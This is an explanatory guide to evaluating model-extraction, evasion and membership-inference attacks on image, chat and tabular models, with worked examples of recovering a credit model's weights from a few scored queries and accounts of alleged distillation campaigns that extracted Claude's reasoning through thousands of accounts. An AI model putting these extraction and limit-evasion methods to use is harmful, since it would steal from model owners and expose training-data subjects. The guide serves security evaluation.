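# How to evaluate attacks that exploit a model's outputs: image classifiers, language models and tabular predictors

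## What a model's outputs reveal and how attackers use it

Companies often sell access to their machine-learning models without handing the models over. A customer sends an input and receives a prediction, while the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and its training data stay on the company's servers. Customers usually pay by the query and reach the model only through an API, an interface that lets one program call another (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025, *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*).

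Every answer a model gives carries some information about the model. A person who collects enough answers may be able to copy the model, find inputs that it gets wrong, or learn whose records were used to train it. Researchers call the model under attack the target model (also the victim, or the teacher). A query is one input and the model's answer to it.

### What three kinds of target return

An image classifier behind a web service may return only a hard label, which is the name of one class. Many services return more. The documentation for Google Cloud's Vision service shows a sample photograph labeled with confidence scores of 0.848 for "Town", 0.804 for "Night", 0.713 for "Alley", and others for several more labels. These scores add up to more than one, so the service must rate each label separately. The classifiers in research papers usually divide a total of one among a fixed list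 of classes. A service can also return an explanation, such as a heat map of the regions that most influenced the prediction.

A chat model sold through an API returns text, which it generates one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every token it might use next, and some APIs expose some of these probabilities. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023) showed developers how to request the log probability of each token in an answer, along with up to five likely alternatives at each position. Many newer models also write out intermediate reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers typically don't show users the full reasoning, according to the *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers.

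A lender's credit model or a bank's fraud detector scores rows of a table. A query to the credit model is one row (income, loan size, missed payments), and the answer may be just "approve" or "decline", or a probability that the applicant will repay. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) found in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* that the commercial prediction services of Google, Amazon, Microsoft and BigML all returned high-precision confidence values with the label.

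### Why a richer answer helps the attacker

A small invented case shows how much a score can give away. Suppose the lender's model is a logistic regression with two inputs, income x₁ (in tens of thousands) and missed payments x₂. It computes the probability of repayment as

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + β))

and the attacker does not know w₁, w₂ or β. The same formula can be turned round to read ln(p / (1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + β, which is an ordinary linear equation, so every query that returns p supplies one equation. The row (0, 0) returns 0.2689, which gives β = −1. The row (1, 0) returns 0.3775, so w₁ = 0.5. The row (0, 1) returns 0.0474, so w₂ = −2. Three queries have recovered the entire model. Had the service returned only hard labels, approving anyone above 0.5, all three rows would have come back "decline" and the attacker would have learned next to nothing.

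Tramèr and colleagues ran this attack on Amazon's service, against models they had trained in their own accounts. It needs d + 1 queries for a model with d inputs. Decision trees need a different attack, because a tree's confidence value reflects how many training records the tree classified correctly on a given branch, and no equation ties it to the input. The value is often distinctive enough to identify the branch, so the attacker can vary the input row and check when the value changes. On BigML, this method copied a tree built from German Credit, a public set of loan applications, in 1,150 queries and about ten and a half minutes. The copy agreed with the original on every input they tried. Using only labels, without confidence scores, the same researchers still matched several types of model on more than 99% of the input space, but needed up to 100 times as many queries.

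This sort of algebra is impractical against a large image classifier, which has millions of parameters, so attackers train an imitation instead. Scores help here too, because a hard label shows only which side of a class boundary an image is on, while a score also shows how near the boundary it is and which other classes came close. Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025), in *Attackers Can Do Better*, reviewed 44 papers on stealing image classifiers and report that every paper that compared the two outputs got better copies from probabilities than from labels. There is less evidence about explanations. Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025), in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, cite a single study, by Miura and colleagues, for the claim that explanations are more useful to attackers than probabilities.

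Attackers who target chat models want the hidden reasoning. Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025) warn in *Antidistillation Sampling* that long reasoning traces make it easier to train another model on the output. O'Shei (2026) reports in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* that OpenAI has since tested this on coding and defensive security work, and that models trained on the exact reasoning did better than models trained on summaries of it. O'Shei gives no figure for the gap, and OpenAI has a commercial interest in keeping its models' reasoning private, but the direction of the result fits what researchers see with labels and scores.

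### Three things an attacker may want

In model extraction, also called model stealing, an attacker queries a model to copy its behaviour or recover its parameters. A firm could copy a competitor's image classifier this way and offer the same service for less, because it didn't have to pay to build its own.

An attacker may also alter an input so that the model gets it wrong. This is called an evasion attack, and the altered input is an adversarial example. For instance, a fraudster might adjust the amount and hour of a transfer until the bank's detector scores it as harmless. With images, the attacker usually changes the pixels in a way that a person would hardly notice.

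Attackers can also target the training data. In membership inference, an attacker uses a model's outputs to decide whether a given record was in its training data. If a lender trained a model only on customers who had fallen behind on their payments, anyone who could establish that a neighbour's record was in the training set would learn that the neighbour had fallen behind. Some models leak training data more directly. Tramèr and colleagues found that a copy of a kernel logistic regression model reveals a good deal about individual training records, because the model contains some of those records.

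Attackers often use one attack to prepare another. Most methods for making adversarial examples need full access to a model's internals, which the attacker lacks for the target but has for a copy. So the attacker copies the target, makes adversarial examples for the copy, and tries them on the original. Oliynyk and colleagues credit Papernot and colleagues with the first demonstration of this approach. The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) adds that whoever holds a copy can study it offline, without the original service's access controls or usage limits, and use it to target the training data. A copy too poor to sell may therefore still be good enough for preparing attacks, so an evaluator has to know what the attacker wants the copy for before calling it a failure.

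### Training a substitute from queries

Most extraction attacks aim to produce a substitute model, which belongs to the attacker and learns from the target's answers. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, divide the work into four stages: choose the inputs, send them to the target, train on what comes back, evaluate the result. An attacker with a query budget of B, the most queries the attacker can afford or the service allows, sends inputs q₁ to q_B, records the responses r₁ to r_B, and ends up with a training set

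D = {(q₁, r₁), …, (q_B, r_B)}.

The attacker then trains the substitute on D using an ordinary training procedure, and never needs the correct answers. If the target labels a photograph of a wolf "dog", that pair goes into D unchanged and the substitute may learn the mistake. Evaluators therefore distinguish accuracy, which is how often a model gives the true answer, from fidelity, which is how often the substitute gives the target's answer.

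For an image classifier, q is a picture and r is a label or a set of scores. *Attackers Can Do Better* reports attacks on three classifiers of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes. The query budgets ranged from 1,000 to 45,000, and the classifiers returned only hard labels. Some attacks chose pictures at random. Others worked in rounds, using the partly trained substitute to choose the pictures most worth querying next.

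For a chat model, q is a prompt and r is text, and the substitute usually starts as a model that has already been trained. Liu and colleagues compared attacks on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an openly available model with 70 billion parameters. Their substitute started as an 8-billion-parameter model from the same family, and the standard budget was 1,000 queries. The smaller model could already follow instructions, so the finished substitute had some of its abilities before the first query. The simplest attack they compared trains the substitute directly on the target's responses. Others generate follow-up questions, or train a second network to tell the target's text from the substitute's and adjust the substitute until the two are hard to distinguish.

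### Distillation with and without permission

The same procedure also has legitimate uses. Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, is a standard way to get a small, cheap model from a large one. The think tank CNAS (2026) gives the example of Black Forest Labs, a maker of image generators, which distilled its premium model into smaller versions and released their weights.

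A model's owner and an attacker differ in their access to the model and their permission to distil it. A company that distils its own model can use the model's internal activations and full probability distributions, and usually has the original training data, while an attacker has only the outputs. Oliynyk and colleagues conclude that a distillation method can be used for extraction if the student needs only the teacher's outputs and trains after the teacher is finished. Permission depends on contracts and licences. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* accordingly defines adversarial distillation as unauthorised and systematic, without referring to any particular technique.

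In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with its chat model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Some of DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning that might lie behind a finished answer. Others asked it to grade answers against a rubric, to produce grades for training another model. Anthropic observes that any one such prompt can look harmless, and that the campaign is recognizable only from the tens of thousands of variations on it. In September 2026, three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused six companies, including the same three, of extracting billions of tokens from American models. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*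 (2026), acknowledges that distillation is a legitimate technique.

Anthropic's post reports the number of exchanges and accounts, which describe effort, but not how much of Claude's ability the other models gained. Sixteen million exchanges might produce a close copy or modestly improve a few skills, and only testing the resulting model could show which.

### How an easy setting can pass for a good attack

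Researchers' practices for such tests come mostly from image classification. Oliynyk and colleagues gathered 97 papers on stealing the behaviour of models and found that 47 of them attack image classifiers. They judged the rest too varied to support general conclusions about method. CIFAR-10 appears in 38 of the 47. The practice of testing a defence against an attacker who knows about it and adapts comes from research on adversarial examples.

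Using popular datasets has not made the results comparable, because attackers differ in what they know. When the same reviewers grouped the image papers by what each attacker knew, the largest group had at most 11 papers. Suppose one paper reports a copy with 90% fidelity and another a copy with 80%. The second may well have the better method if its attacker had only hard labels and unrelated pictures, while the first attacker had confidence scores and pictures from the target's own training set.

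The choice of target can also change the score. The three CIFAR-10 classifiers in *Attackers Can Do Better* ranged in accuracy from 91.76% to 97.14%, and the more accurate targets could be copied with higher fidelity, because substitutes reproduce a target's correct answers much more readily than its errors. Choosing a more accurate target could therefore raise an attack's reported fidelity even if the attack stayed the same. Success on an easy task is also weak evidence of success on a harder one. Oliynyk and colleagues mention an attack that queries the target with random noise, which works on classifiers of handwritten digits but fails on CIFAR-10.

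Evaluations of attacks on language models have the same problem. Liu and colleagues complain that studies of extraction vary the models, the data and the query budget all at once, so any of these could explain why one attack appears stronger than another. A company that ranks threats by published scores may therefore spend its money defending against the wrong one.

The remedy is to fix the setting before reporting a score. An evaluator who does so works in roughly this order:

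1. State what the attacker knows about the target and its training data, and which outputs the attacker sees.
2. Count what the attack costs, in queries first, and then in money and computing.
3. If the goal is a copy, measure the copy by means that suit the target. Accuracy and fidelity serve for image classifiers. A language model also needs tests of capability, meaning its scores on tasks with known answers, and a tabular model needs test rows that match the question.
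4. If the goal is a changed answer, define success before attacking, then report the share of attempts that meet the definition.
5. If the goal is training data, compare the attack with a guesser that never queries the target.
6. Run the attack again with defences in place, let the attacker adapt to them, and try a live service where law and ethics allow.
7. Before moving the protocol to another kind of model, check each step for assumptions that hold only for the old one.

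## Stating what the attacker knows and sees

Researchers usually describe these attacks as "black-box", meaning that the attacker can send inputs and read outputs but cannot look inside the model. The term doesn't specify which outputs the attacker sees. Liu and colleagues use it for an attacker who gets only text from a chat model. The attacker in *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) is also "black-box", but sees the probability of each token as well. Only the second attacker can rank candidate sentences by their probability.

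The gap grows when a service returns explanations. *SoK* (a "systematization of knowledge", or survey) by Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026) reviewed 25 studies of attacks that exploit explanations. In one, by Milli and colleagues, the target returned gradients, which show how much the output would shift if each input changed slightly. The attacker couldn't see the parameters, so most researchers would call the attack black-box. But a copy of a handwritten-digit classifier reached 95% accuracy after 10 gradient queries, compared with 1,000 label queries.

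Copying the lender's logistic regression from scores took three queries. If the service also returned the gradient of p, an attacker could copy the whole model with one query, because that gradient is p(1 − p) × (w₁, w₂). For the row (0, 0), the service would return p = 0.2689 and a gradient of (0.098, −0.393). Dividing the gradient by p(1 − p) = 0.1966 gives w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = −2, and p alone gives β = −1, as before.

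A threat model is a written statement of the attacker's goal, knowledge and abilities. Evaluators should write it before the first experiment, because afterwards they will be tempted to describe whatever setting made the attack work. Only a small fraction of the 47 image-classifier papers that Oliynyk and colleagues reviewed stated a threat model outright, so the reviewers had to infer most of the assumptions from the experiments. Some papers stated one but ran no experiment that matched it.

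### A scheme with 24 combinations

Oliynyk and colleagues sort attacks only by the attacker's knowledge. They leave out the goal and the number of queries because researchers can measure and report those for any attack. A change in knowledge, however, can produce a different attack, as when someone gives real photographs to an attack designed to work without any.

The scheme starts with the attacker's data. Suppose the target recognises road signs and learned from photographs taken in Germany. The attacker may have:

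- original data, from the same distribution as the target's training data, such as more photographs from the same collection
- problem-domain data, on the same subject but from a different distribution, such as road signs photographed in Japan
- non-problem-domain data, which has nothing to do with the task, such as pictures of furniture
- no real data, in which case the attacker makes up the images and the attack counts as "data-free".

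The evaluator should next state what the target returns: hard labels, confidence scores, or explanations (which include gradients). The evaluator should also state whether the substitute has the same architecture as the target, meaning the arrangement of its layers rather than its parameters. An attacker who knows the architecture can copy it in the substitute, and adversarial examples then transfer better. If the attacker is assumed not to know the architecture, the evaluator should give the substitute a different one.

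Four kinds of data, three kinds of output and two options for architecture make 24 combinations. Oliynyk and colleagues argue that two attacks can be compared fairly only if they share a combination, and by that standard most of the 47 papers can be compared with only a few others. A quarter of the combinations have no papers, and more than half have three or fewer. The most common combination is unrelated data, hard labels and a different architecture, with at most 11 papers. Two of the 11 give too little detail about the target's architecture to be placed with certainty.

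No paper combines explanations with problem-domain data or with unrelated data. Problem-domain data is the least studied of the four kinds, although the reviewers suspect it may be the most realistic for images. That seems right, because a firm that wants to copy a competitor's sign reader can photograph signs itself but probably cannot get the competitor's own collection.

Which combination of attacker knowledge and visible outputs to test depends on the evaluation's purpose. An attack that needs little knowledge threatens more services, so testing it gives a better indication of everyday risk. Someone testing a defence should assume a well-informed attacker, because a defence that withstands that attacker gives better grounds for confidence.

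### A second scheme, built from evasion attacks

Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in another *SoK*, based their scheme on 164 attacks that make adversarial examples for image classifiers. They first separate attackers who can query the target before sending the final altered input from those who can't. For example, someone writing malware to get past a particular victim's scanner may be unable to test it first. They then divide the attackers who can query by what the target returns: a hard label, scores for only the top few classes, or scores for every class.

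The other two questions are about the quality and quantity of the attacker's own data. Quality is how much the distribution of its images or labels overlaps with that of the target's training data, and the overlap can be absent, partial or complete. Quantity is whether the attacker has enough data to train a useful model.

This also happens to produce 24 combinations, from four kinds of access (no queries, or queries with one of three outputs) and six kinds of data. Half of them are empty. Only one of the 164 attacks was designed for a service that returns the top few scores, though commercial services often do this. Eight of the twelve empty combinations describe an attacker with plenty of data that overlaps partly or not at all with the target's. Suya and colleagues think this may be the most relevant case in practice, since anyone can download a large, roughly suitable set of images. Both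 reviews found that researchers have mostly neglected attackers whose data is plausible but imperfect.

Many of the differences between the schemes come from the attacks they were built for. Copying a model's behaviour requires its answers, so Oliynyk and colleagues have no category for an attacker who cannot see any. An evasion attack can work without queries if adversarial examples made for another model transfer to the target, so Suya and colleagues include that category. They also distinguish attackers who see only the top few scores from those who see the full list, and attackers who have a handful of pictures from those who have a large collection. Oliynyk and colleagues' scheme puts an attacker with 50 original photographs in the same category as one with 50,000.

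However, the evasion scheme has no category for architecture or explanations. It also puts attackers with no data in the same row as attackers with a few irrelevant pictures, whereas the extraction scheme separates them. Its line between sufficient and insufficient data is vague. Suya and colleagues suggest that data might count as sufficient if a model trained on it comes within some percentage of the target's accuracy, but they don't specify the percentage. An evaluator can avoid this problem by stating how many images the attacker has.

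### What outsiders can really see

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry. About a third (32.8%) said outsiders could query their model and see its outputs, but had no access to its parameters or training data. Another quarter said outsiders had no access to anything. Only 6.6% said their training data was public, so for most real targets it is generous to assume that the attacker has the original training data.

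The assumption is sometimes reasonable, though. About 17% of the respondents who kept their training data closed had taken more than half of it from public sources. An attacker who guesses those sources could collect much of the same data without breaking into any system.

Grosse and colleagues also found that in roughly 10% of cases, outsiders could see a model's outputs but could not submit their own queries. Neither scheme covers such an attacker, who has to learn from the answers to other people's queries, and the survey found hardly any research on this.

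An evaluation should also state where the attacker's explanations came from. In the cases that Oksuz and colleagues reviewed, the service might return an explanation with its answer, or the attacker might work one out from ordinary predictions. An explanation written for another customer might leak, someone with inside access might compute one, or a company might publish a simplified model that explains the original. Switching off explanations in the API stops only attackers who get them from the API. Oksuz and colleagues therefore recommend stating who sent the query, whose record it concerned and who the attacker is, since these may be three different people.

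### Cases the categories do not settle

Researchers often split a public dataset in two, train the target on one half and give the other half to the attacker. Under a strict definition, the attacker's half is not original data, because it contains none of the images the target was trained on. Oliynyk and colleagues still count it as original because both halves have the same distribution, and Suya and colleagues' definition of complete overlap leads to the same conclusion.

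That choice is sensible for copying a model or fooling it, because similar images help the attacker. For membership inference, treating the two halves as equivalent would be a serious mistake, because the whole task is to tell them apart. A careful statement gives the facts instead of the label, for example "25,000 images from the same collection, none of them used to train the target".

Supposedly unrelated data is also a problem, because it is often partly related. For example, ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs, contains many dogs, and CIFAR-10 has a "dog" class. Some researchers remove the overlapping images, while others keep them and report how many there are. Removing them gives a cleaner experiment, but keeping them may be more realistic, since a real attacker would have no reason to discard useful images.

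"Data-free" is the most ambiguous term. Suppose an attacker trains a substitute model using only queries made by an image generator, which was itself trained on thousands of real photographs. Oliynyk and colleagues class this attack as data-free, but concede that such a generator needs the same data as an attack that queries unrelated photographs.

Suya and colleagues have a better rule for this case. If an attack relies only on a pretrained model (one already trained for another purpose), they record the attacker as having no data of their own, but rate data quality by what the pretrained model was trained on. By that rule, a generator trained on pictures much like the target's would indirectly give the attacker high-quality data. Whichever rule evaluators choose, they should list every model the attacker uses and what it was trained on.

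The same goes for the substitute, which can also start out pretrained. Oliynyk and colleagues cite work showing that this can give an attacker a significant advantage, but 29 of the 47 papers they reviewed do not report how the substitute was initialized. Of the 18 that do, nine trained it from scratch, seven began with a pretrained model and two tried both. Because reporting was so patchy, the reviewers left pretraining out of their 24 combinations, so two papers can match on all three questions and still not be comparable.

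Reporting was worse for the targets, for which only seven papers gave this information. The omission matters because a target and a substitute may start from the same model. Almost half of the practitioners whom Grosse and colleagues surveyed said that they fine-tune a third party's model, meaning that they continue its training on their own data. If that model is public, an attacker can start from it too.

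### Refilling the scheme for a language model

Language models need a different list of outputs. *Beyond Indistinguishability* (2026), which studies the extraction of training text through an API, measures access by m, the number of candidate tokens returned with a probability at each step. At m = 0 the attacker sees only text, and at the maximum they see a score for every token in the model's vocabulary. Common APIs stop at 20. Reporting m is more informative than writing "black-box" or even "token probabilities".

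The description of what the attacker sees needs to cover reasoning text separately, because it can be complete, summarised or missing. According to Anthropic's documentation, developers who use Claude get at most a summary of its reasoning, and a setting can omit the summary. The API also sends an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, which the developer returns unchanged in later turns. A researcher who trains a substitute model on complete reasoning from an open model is therefore studying an attacker who sees more than a Claude customer does.

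These details vary even between models from the same company. OpenAI's API reference page *Create chat completion* says that the available settings can differ between models, particularly for newer reasoning models. A statement of what the attacker knows and sees should therefore name the exact model and the date.

The four kinds of data are harder to apply to language models, because outsiders seldom know what a model was trained on. Suya and colleagues give GPT-4's proprietary training data as an example when they describe the case of no overlap. But unknown overlap should be a separate category, because training data drawn from a large part of the web may well include the public question sets that an attacker uses as prompts.

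An evaluator can state where the prompts came from. Liu and colleagues drew theirs from twelve public collections, including real conversations with chatbots, school mathematics problems and trivia questions. They used only the questions, discarded the supplied answers, and tested the substitutes on separate prompts. Each of these choices belongs in the statement, since an attacker who also trained on the supplied answers would be learning from more than the target model's outputs.

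Attacks that extract training text often also assume that the attacker already has part of that text. In *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction*, the attacker has no access to the training data but has the opening words of a passage that they know or suspect was in it. This is a strong assumption when the training data is secret. It may be realistic for a newspaper checking whether a model memorised its articles, and much less so for a stranger looking for private emails.

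Asking whether the substitute and target share an architecture also stops being useful. Liu and colleagues used a target and substitute from the Llama family that differ almost ninefold in size, and the Qwen models in their tests of defences differ by roughly as much. Models from one family have probably learned from similar text, so the substitute may have an advantage that an attacker on a closed model would lack. Since the substitute in these attacks almost always starts pretrained, the statement should identify the starting model and its relation to the target.

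If the target has a defence, the statement should also cover what the attacker knows about it. Liu and colleagues assume that their attacker knows no secret keys, watermark rules or detection thresholds, and never sees the answer the model would have given without the defence.

### Refilling the scheme for a tabular model

Anyone who attacks an image classifier knows that an image is a grid of pixels, usually with values from 0 to 255. A row in a lender's table has no such standard format, so the attacker may not know which columns the model uses, whether income is monthly or yearly, or whether "3" in the housing column means renting or owning.

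Unlike the two schemes for images, an older one covers this kind of ignorance. Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *Technical Report*, describe an attacker by the features (input columns) that the attacker knows, the learning algorithm, the training records available, and the features that the attacker can change. They give the example of a malware detector that uses some features anyone could guess, such as the system calls a program makes, and others that the vendor keeps secret, such as a reputation score. A credit model might likewise combine the answers on an application form with a score that the applicant never sees.

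Scaling is another obstacle. Before training, developers usually convert columns to a common scale, so that an income of 40,000 does not outweigh two missed payments just because the number is larger. Tasumi, Iwahana and colleagues (2021), in *First to Possess His Statistics*, point out that earlier data-free attacks assumed that the attacker could scale queries exactly as the target did. This is easy with images, but with a table the attacker has to know the range or the average of every column.

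Stand-in data is also scarcer, because a lender's past applications aren't publicly available the way photographs on the web are. Published statistics may be the best that an attacker can find, and Tasumi and colleagues designed an attack that uses them. For each numerical column, it draws random values from a normal distribution with the published mean and variance, or spreads them evenly between the published minimum and maximum. The attacker then sends the resulting rows to the model as queries. This attacker has no records but knows something about the data, and so falls somewhere between an attacker with problem-domain data and one with no data.

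The attacker in that experiment knew more than the word "public" suggests. For the main tests, Tasumi and colleagues calculated the "public" statistics from a fifth of the dataset that supplied the target's training records. For categorical columns, they picked values from real records, so the attacker in effect knew the codes.

They then tried the attack with statistics that were actually public. Their target model predicted diabetes from eight columns, and the medical literature gave them means and variances for five, all from patients who had the disease. They filled the other three columns with random numbers. Accuracy fell by about 15 points and fidelity by about 30. They attributed most of the loss to the lack of statistics for healthy patients. "The attacker knows public statistics" would describe either version of the experiment, so evaluators should state which columns the statistics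 cover and which people they describe.

A more informative output can make up for an attacker's weak knowledge of the data. Oksuz and colleagues describe an attack by Aïvodji and colleagues on a model trained on the Adult dataset, a table of census records. The attacker knew how the values in each column were distributed, but not how the columns varied together. The target returned counterfactual explanations, which are rows similar to the one queried that would have received the other decision. For example, a lender might tell a rejected applicant that an income of 32,000 would have been enough. With 1,000 queries, the attacker's copy of the model agreed with the target about 93% of the time.

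Strong assumptions are acceptable if the researcher states them. *CaFA* (2025), an evasion attack on tabular models, assumes the attacker knows the target's architecture and the rules that govern its columns, and has a sample dataset for learning how the columns relate. Few outsiders would know all that, but because the assumptions are stated, readers can see that the results describe an attacker with close to an insider's knowledge.

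### Three complete statements

The statements below are invented examples, and their query budgets are placeholders. All three attackers want to copy the target. If they wanted to change its answer instead, each statement would also need to list the parts of the input the attacker can alter. If they wanted training data, it would need to list the records the attacker already has.

| | Image classifier | Chat model | Credit model |
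|---|---|---|---|
| Target | A web service that sorts pictures into ten classes; one fixed version | One named model version, on a stated date | A lender's model for loan applications; one fixed version |
| Goal | A copy that gives the same labels | A smaller model with the target's skill at mathematics | A copy that predicts the lender's decisions |
| Outputs | Hard label only | Text and a summary of the reasoning; no token probabilities (m = 0) | Decision and probability of repayment; no explanation |
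| Queries | The attacker chooses each picture and can adapt to earlier answers; budget 20,000 | The attacker chooses each prompt and can adapt to earlier answers; budget 1,000 | The attacker can fill in every column and can adapt to earlier answers; budget 1,000 |
| Attacker's data | 50,000 web photographs of the same ten kinds of object; none from the target's own collection | Public mathematics questions without their answers; overlap with the training corpus unknown | No customer records; published national means and variances for income and age only |
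| Input format | Known: image size and pixel range | Known: text up to a length limit | Column names, units and category codes known from the application form; the lender's scaling unknown |
| Target's architecture | Unknown; the substitute uses a different one | Unknown | Unknown |
| Substitute's starting point | Pretrained on ImageNet | An open 8-billion-parameter model from another family, already trained to follow instructions | Trained from scratch |
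| Other models used | None | None | None |
| Defences | None | None beyond the provider's normal usage limits | None |

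## Counting what an attack costs

The query budgets in the table above are limits set from outside the attack, and a monitoring system can reduce them by closing the attacker's account. The number of queries an attack needs depends on the attack itself, for instance on how many answers the substitute must learn from before it stops improving. Oliynyk and colleagues found that some papers use the terms for these two quantities interchangeably, and that it was hard to work out from published results how many queries an attack had needed.

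Suppose a researcher allows 50,000 queries and the copy's fidelity levels off after 12,000. To notice this and stop, a real attacker would need a validation set of inputs that the target has labelled but the copy has not trained on. Oliynyk and colleagues recommend also counting the queries used to label this set. If the attacker checked the copy on another 3,000 inputs, the attack needed 15,000 of the 50,000 allowed queries.

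The evaluator also queries the target to test the finished copy. Those queries don't count toward the attacker's total as long as the attacker never uses the answers. But if a researcher trains ten substitutes and reports whichever did best on the test set, the test queries were used to choose a substitute, as validation queries are, and they belong in the total.

Failed experiments are also part of the effort an attack takes. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a laboratory that sent Claude more than 12,000 test requests, each using a different technique to extract the model's reasoning. Claude rejected the vast majority. The laboratory then ran a larger campaign using the techniques that had worked. Leaving out the test requests would understate the effort behind that campaign.

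### What attacks on image classifiers spend

Most of the experiments in the 47 image-classifier papers used fewer than 50,000 queries, and many used between 10,000 and 50,000. Hardly any used between 50,000 and 100,000, or between 500,000 and 1 million. But experiments with more than 1 million queries were common, at least for CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs.

Oliynyk and colleagues traced the second cluster to data-free attacks, which usually need millions of queries before the substitute stops improving. An attacker who queries real photographs runs out of them before reaching that point. Some of the smaller query counts may therefore reflect the size of a public dataset more than the number of queries the attack needs, which is another reason to report how many queries had been made when fidelity levelled off.

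A raw count also ignores how hard the target is to copy. Two ratios try to correct for this. If an attack uses Q queries against a target with N training samples and P parameters, they are

queries per training sample = Q / N

queries per parameter = Q / P.

An attack that sends 20,000 queries to a classifier trained on 50,000 images uses 0.4 queries per training sample. Most attacks in the review used between 0.01 and 1, while data-free attacks with millions of queries used at least 100. Oliynyk and colleagues interpret this to mean that an attacker without data needs, on average, at least 100 queries to make up for each image the target learned from. Those images were small and low-resolution, and nobody knows whether data-free attacks would work on larger ones.

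The second ratio is easier to distort. Suppose an attack needs 20,000 queries to copy a network with 10 million parameters, which is 0.002 queries per parameter. If the owner replaces the network with one twice the size that gives the same answers, the ratio falls to 0.001. The attack now looks twice as efficient, although it still needs 20,000 queries.

Researchers who train their own target and companies that test their own models can compute both ratios. An outsider attacking a commercial service usually knows neither N nor P. With an open language model, the outsider typically knows P but not N, and even then the queries-per-parameter ratio means little. Liu and colleagues' standard budget of 1,000 queries against a 70-billion-parameter model is about 0.000000014 queries per parameter. The ratio doesn't account for the length of each answer or for everything the substitute had learned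 before the first query.

### Limits in practice

Few of the image attacks would fit within the tighter query limits that companies describe. Oliynyk and colleagues compare the published query counts with a survey of practitioners by Grosse and colleagues. The most common answer in the survey was that outsiders could not query the model at all, and the second most common was that queries were unlimited. Some respondents reported limits below 1,000 queries, or below 100. Since there is no typical limit to assume, an evaluator should find out the limit on the service in question.

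A limit of 1,000 queries would rule out most of the published image attacks, but it would protect a lender's model much less. If the service returns probabilities, 100 queries are enough to solve for all the parameters of a logistic regression with 99 inputs.

A limit on each account is also different from a limit on the attacker, who may have many accounts. In *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling*, Diao, Gai and colleagues (2026) describe an attacker with K accounts that can each send T queries, for a total of K × T queries. The service sets T, but the attacker can still raise the total by adding accounts.

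The campaigns that Anthropic alleged in February 2026 suggest how many queries an attacker can make by using many accounts. They involved more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 accounts, or roughly 670 per account. If every account had made that many, a cap of 1,000 queries per account would have stopped none of them. A cap of 100 would have required at least 160,000 accounts. That is a real obstacle, but an attacker can overcome it by paying for more accounts.

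The exchanges were probably spread unevenly across the accounts. Anthropic attributes over 13 million of them to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. It says that Moonshot used hundreds of accounts, which implies an average of more than 3,400 exchanges per account. The cap of 1,000 would therefore have restricted Moonshot. One proxy network that resold access to Claude ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the attack requests with those of unrelated customers.

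Later allegations involve larger numbers. In June 2026, Anthropic told US senators that operators affiliated with Alibaba had conducted more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to a Reuters story republished as Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*. That is about 1,150 per account. Anthropic's September report then gave totals for five companies:

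| Company | Exchanges alleged in February 2026 | Exchanges alleged in September 2026 | Period of the September figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu | Not named | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
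| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No total given | – |

The June and September figures for Alibaba overlap, so adding them would count some exchanges twice. The periods covered also differ too much in length to rank the companies by total exchanges. DeepSeek's 12.1 million exchanges took two weeks, an average of about 860,000 a day, while Moonshot's 23 million took up to three months. Alibaba's traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges in a day.

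All these numbers come from Anthropic, and readers cannot check them against its logs. None of the three companies accused in February had responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*, and Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, reported that commentators were sceptical, mostly because Anthropic has itself faced accusations over how it collected training data. The charge of hypocrisy may be fair, but it doesn't show whether the counts are accurate.

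The dispute over evidence grew in July, after American officials accused Moonshot of distilling US models to build Kimi K3. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported that researchers saw no evidence for the claim. China's Ministry of Commerce also said the accusations lacked evidence, and added that many US companies had distilled Chinese models (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026). Both responses came before Anthropic's September report, which is much more detailed than its February post.

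### An exchange is not a training example

Even if the counts are right, they don't measure how much training data anyone obtained. Anthropic attributes over 3 million exchanges in ten days of June to Zhipu, and says most of them were used to clean up answers already collected. It also alleges that Moonshot passed its own customers' requests to Claude and showed them the replies, so those exchanges served customers as well as producing training data. Dividing a copy's improvement by the total number of exchanges would therefore underestimate how much each training example contributed.

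A count of queries can also miss data that the attacker got without querying the model. SenseTime, another company in the September report, allegedly bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude. Both schemes in the previous section left out this kind of attacker, who learns from answers to other people's queries. The entry for such an attacker should give the number of transcripts bought and the price paid.

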